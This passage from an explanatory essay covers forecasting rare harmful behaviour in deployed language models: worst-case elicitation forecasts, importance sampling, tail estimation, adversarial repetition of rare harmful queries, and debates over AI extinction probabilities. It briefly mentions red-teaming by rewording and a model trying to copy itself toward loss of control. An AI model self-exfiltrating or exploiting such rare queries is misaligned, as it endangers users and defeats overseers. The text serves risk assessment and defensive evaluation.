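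These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, and quoting each model's worst size makes the method look as bad as possible. But more data didn't reliably make the forecasts accurate. For a similar score on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. The true curve may also bend, in either direction. The third and most dangerous source is a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test, because a line fitted to the other queries cannot predict its effect. If one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it, while a deployment of 100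 million will include it about 1,000 times.

Their remedy is to train the model until its worst scores lie close to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without them, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A gentler version cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered ordinary prompts normally.

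Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but only someone with access to the model's weights can use it.

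Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the probability of failure enormously. For one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test that includes only one wording of each question is therefore weak evidence about the other wordings. They report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries, but the forecasting task was easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both.

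*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on products such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a reply above a certain length, 10% of those produce one above a greater length, and 10% of those produce one above a still greater length, the probability of a reply that long is one in 1,000. The method can estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 replies. But its prompts are strings of text generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

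### New tools and deliberate misuse

Jones and colleagues' method requires the test queries and the deployment queries to come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial release. Any reference class must resemble the deployment, but this is harder to achieve here because the forecast depends on the rarest queries.

Test queries can closely match deployment queries overall and still miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes. If two in every billion deployment queries are of a kind that the test distribution never produces, no comparison of ordinary samples will reveal the difference, but a deployment of a billion queries should still contain two of that kind.

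A new tool can violate the condition for every query at once. Suppose a bank tests an assistant that can only answer questions, then lets it make payments. The probability of an unauthorised payment was exactly zero throughout the test, so there are no near misses to fit a line to. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues say that even choosing risky old conversations may not reveal what a model does with new abilities.

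Deliberate misuse violates the condition because attackers don't choose queries at random. An attacker who finds the one-in-100,000 query in the invented table can repeat it. If each attempt has a one-in-460 chance of producing a harmful answer, about 1,400 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. If the attacker posts the query online, it stops being rare. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies, and say that real attackers may adapt.

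If dangerous queries might be up to ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a developer can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many queries, as Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests. In the invented example, for a deployment of 100,000 queries, this raises the forecast for the worst query from one in 460 to one in 60. The adjustment doesn't help with kinds of query that were absent from the test, because multiplying their frequency of zero by ten still gives zero.

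### Harms with no record

Some harms have no near misses either. The most discussed example is human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of its probability, because all three ways to justify such an estimate fail.

We can't estimate the probability of human extinction from AI from past frequencies, because there is no suitable reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. We also can't calculate the probability from a theory, as we can for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does, but AI has no comparable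 theory. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters.

Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never forecasts below 1%. Telling them apart by squared error with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts. It would still take about 100 million under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

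This last argument applies fully to a single deployment. A consultant with an excellent record of predicting failures that occur in 1% of conversations has shown almost no ability to predict failures that occur in one in a million. The argument about reference classes applies less often, because most harms that a deployment could cause are much less unusual than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. They hold governments to a stricter standard because a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine.

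### Estimating the steps

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that probabilities help people reason about events with no clear reference class, and that much of their value to policymakers comes from identifying precursors, the events that would come before a catastrophe. In practice this means looking for analogous cases, or dividing the path to the harm into steps and estimating the probability of each.

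Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to control the chemicals added to drinking water, and no such agent has ever poisoned anyone (the example and its numbers are invented). Records of older control software are an analogous class. They are good evidence about valves, sensors and inattentive staff, which the new system will share, but poor evidence about the agent's own mistakes. The company can therefore use different evidence for each step:

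1. In simulations, the agent gives an unsafe command once in 100,000 tasks, or ten times a year at a million tasks a year.
2. In the older systems, the automatic safety limit fails to block one unsafe command in 1,000.
3. Staff fail to notice the problem in time in one case in ten.

Multiplying the three figures gives 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.001, or a 0.1% chance of a poisoning each year. Each step has a reference class, even though the poisoning has none.

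The weak point is again the assumption that failures are independent. An intruder who takes over the agent might also switch off the limit and falsify the readings that staff rely on. If such intrusions account for 1% of unsafe commands, the annual chance rises to about 10%, a hundred times the first estimate. The calculation also covers only the paths to failure that somebody thought to include.

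An estimate this uncertain can still support a decision. A mechanical valve that the agent can't override and that costs $100,000 a year is worth buying if it lowers the annual risk of a $1 billion disaster by more than one in 10,000. Both estimates are well above that. A regulator could also require the valve and publish the reasoning, which would largely meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification.

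The company can also count how often the steps occur. If the limit blocks 50 unsafe commands in the first year instead of the expected ten, the company learns that its first estimate was five times too low, probably before anyone has been hurt.

The method fails when a crucial step has no record and no close analogy. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the probability that releasing one model will lead to people permanently losing control of AI. Some steps can be tested, such as whether the model tries to copy itself when given the chance. But nobody has data on whether such an attempt would succeed against the whole world's defences, so the developer could use any number from one in ten to one in a billion for that step. The final estimate would mostly reflect that guess, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimate shouldn't decide the matter.

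They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. A reader of their essay objected that policies should also work out well if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because a lack of evidence doesn't justify assuming a low probability any more than a high one. For a single release, both criteria support precautions that sacrifice little benefit and that the developer can later relax, such as starting with few users and withholding the most powerful tools. The criteria don't settle whether to release the model when the benefits are large and the only adequate precaution would be not to release it.
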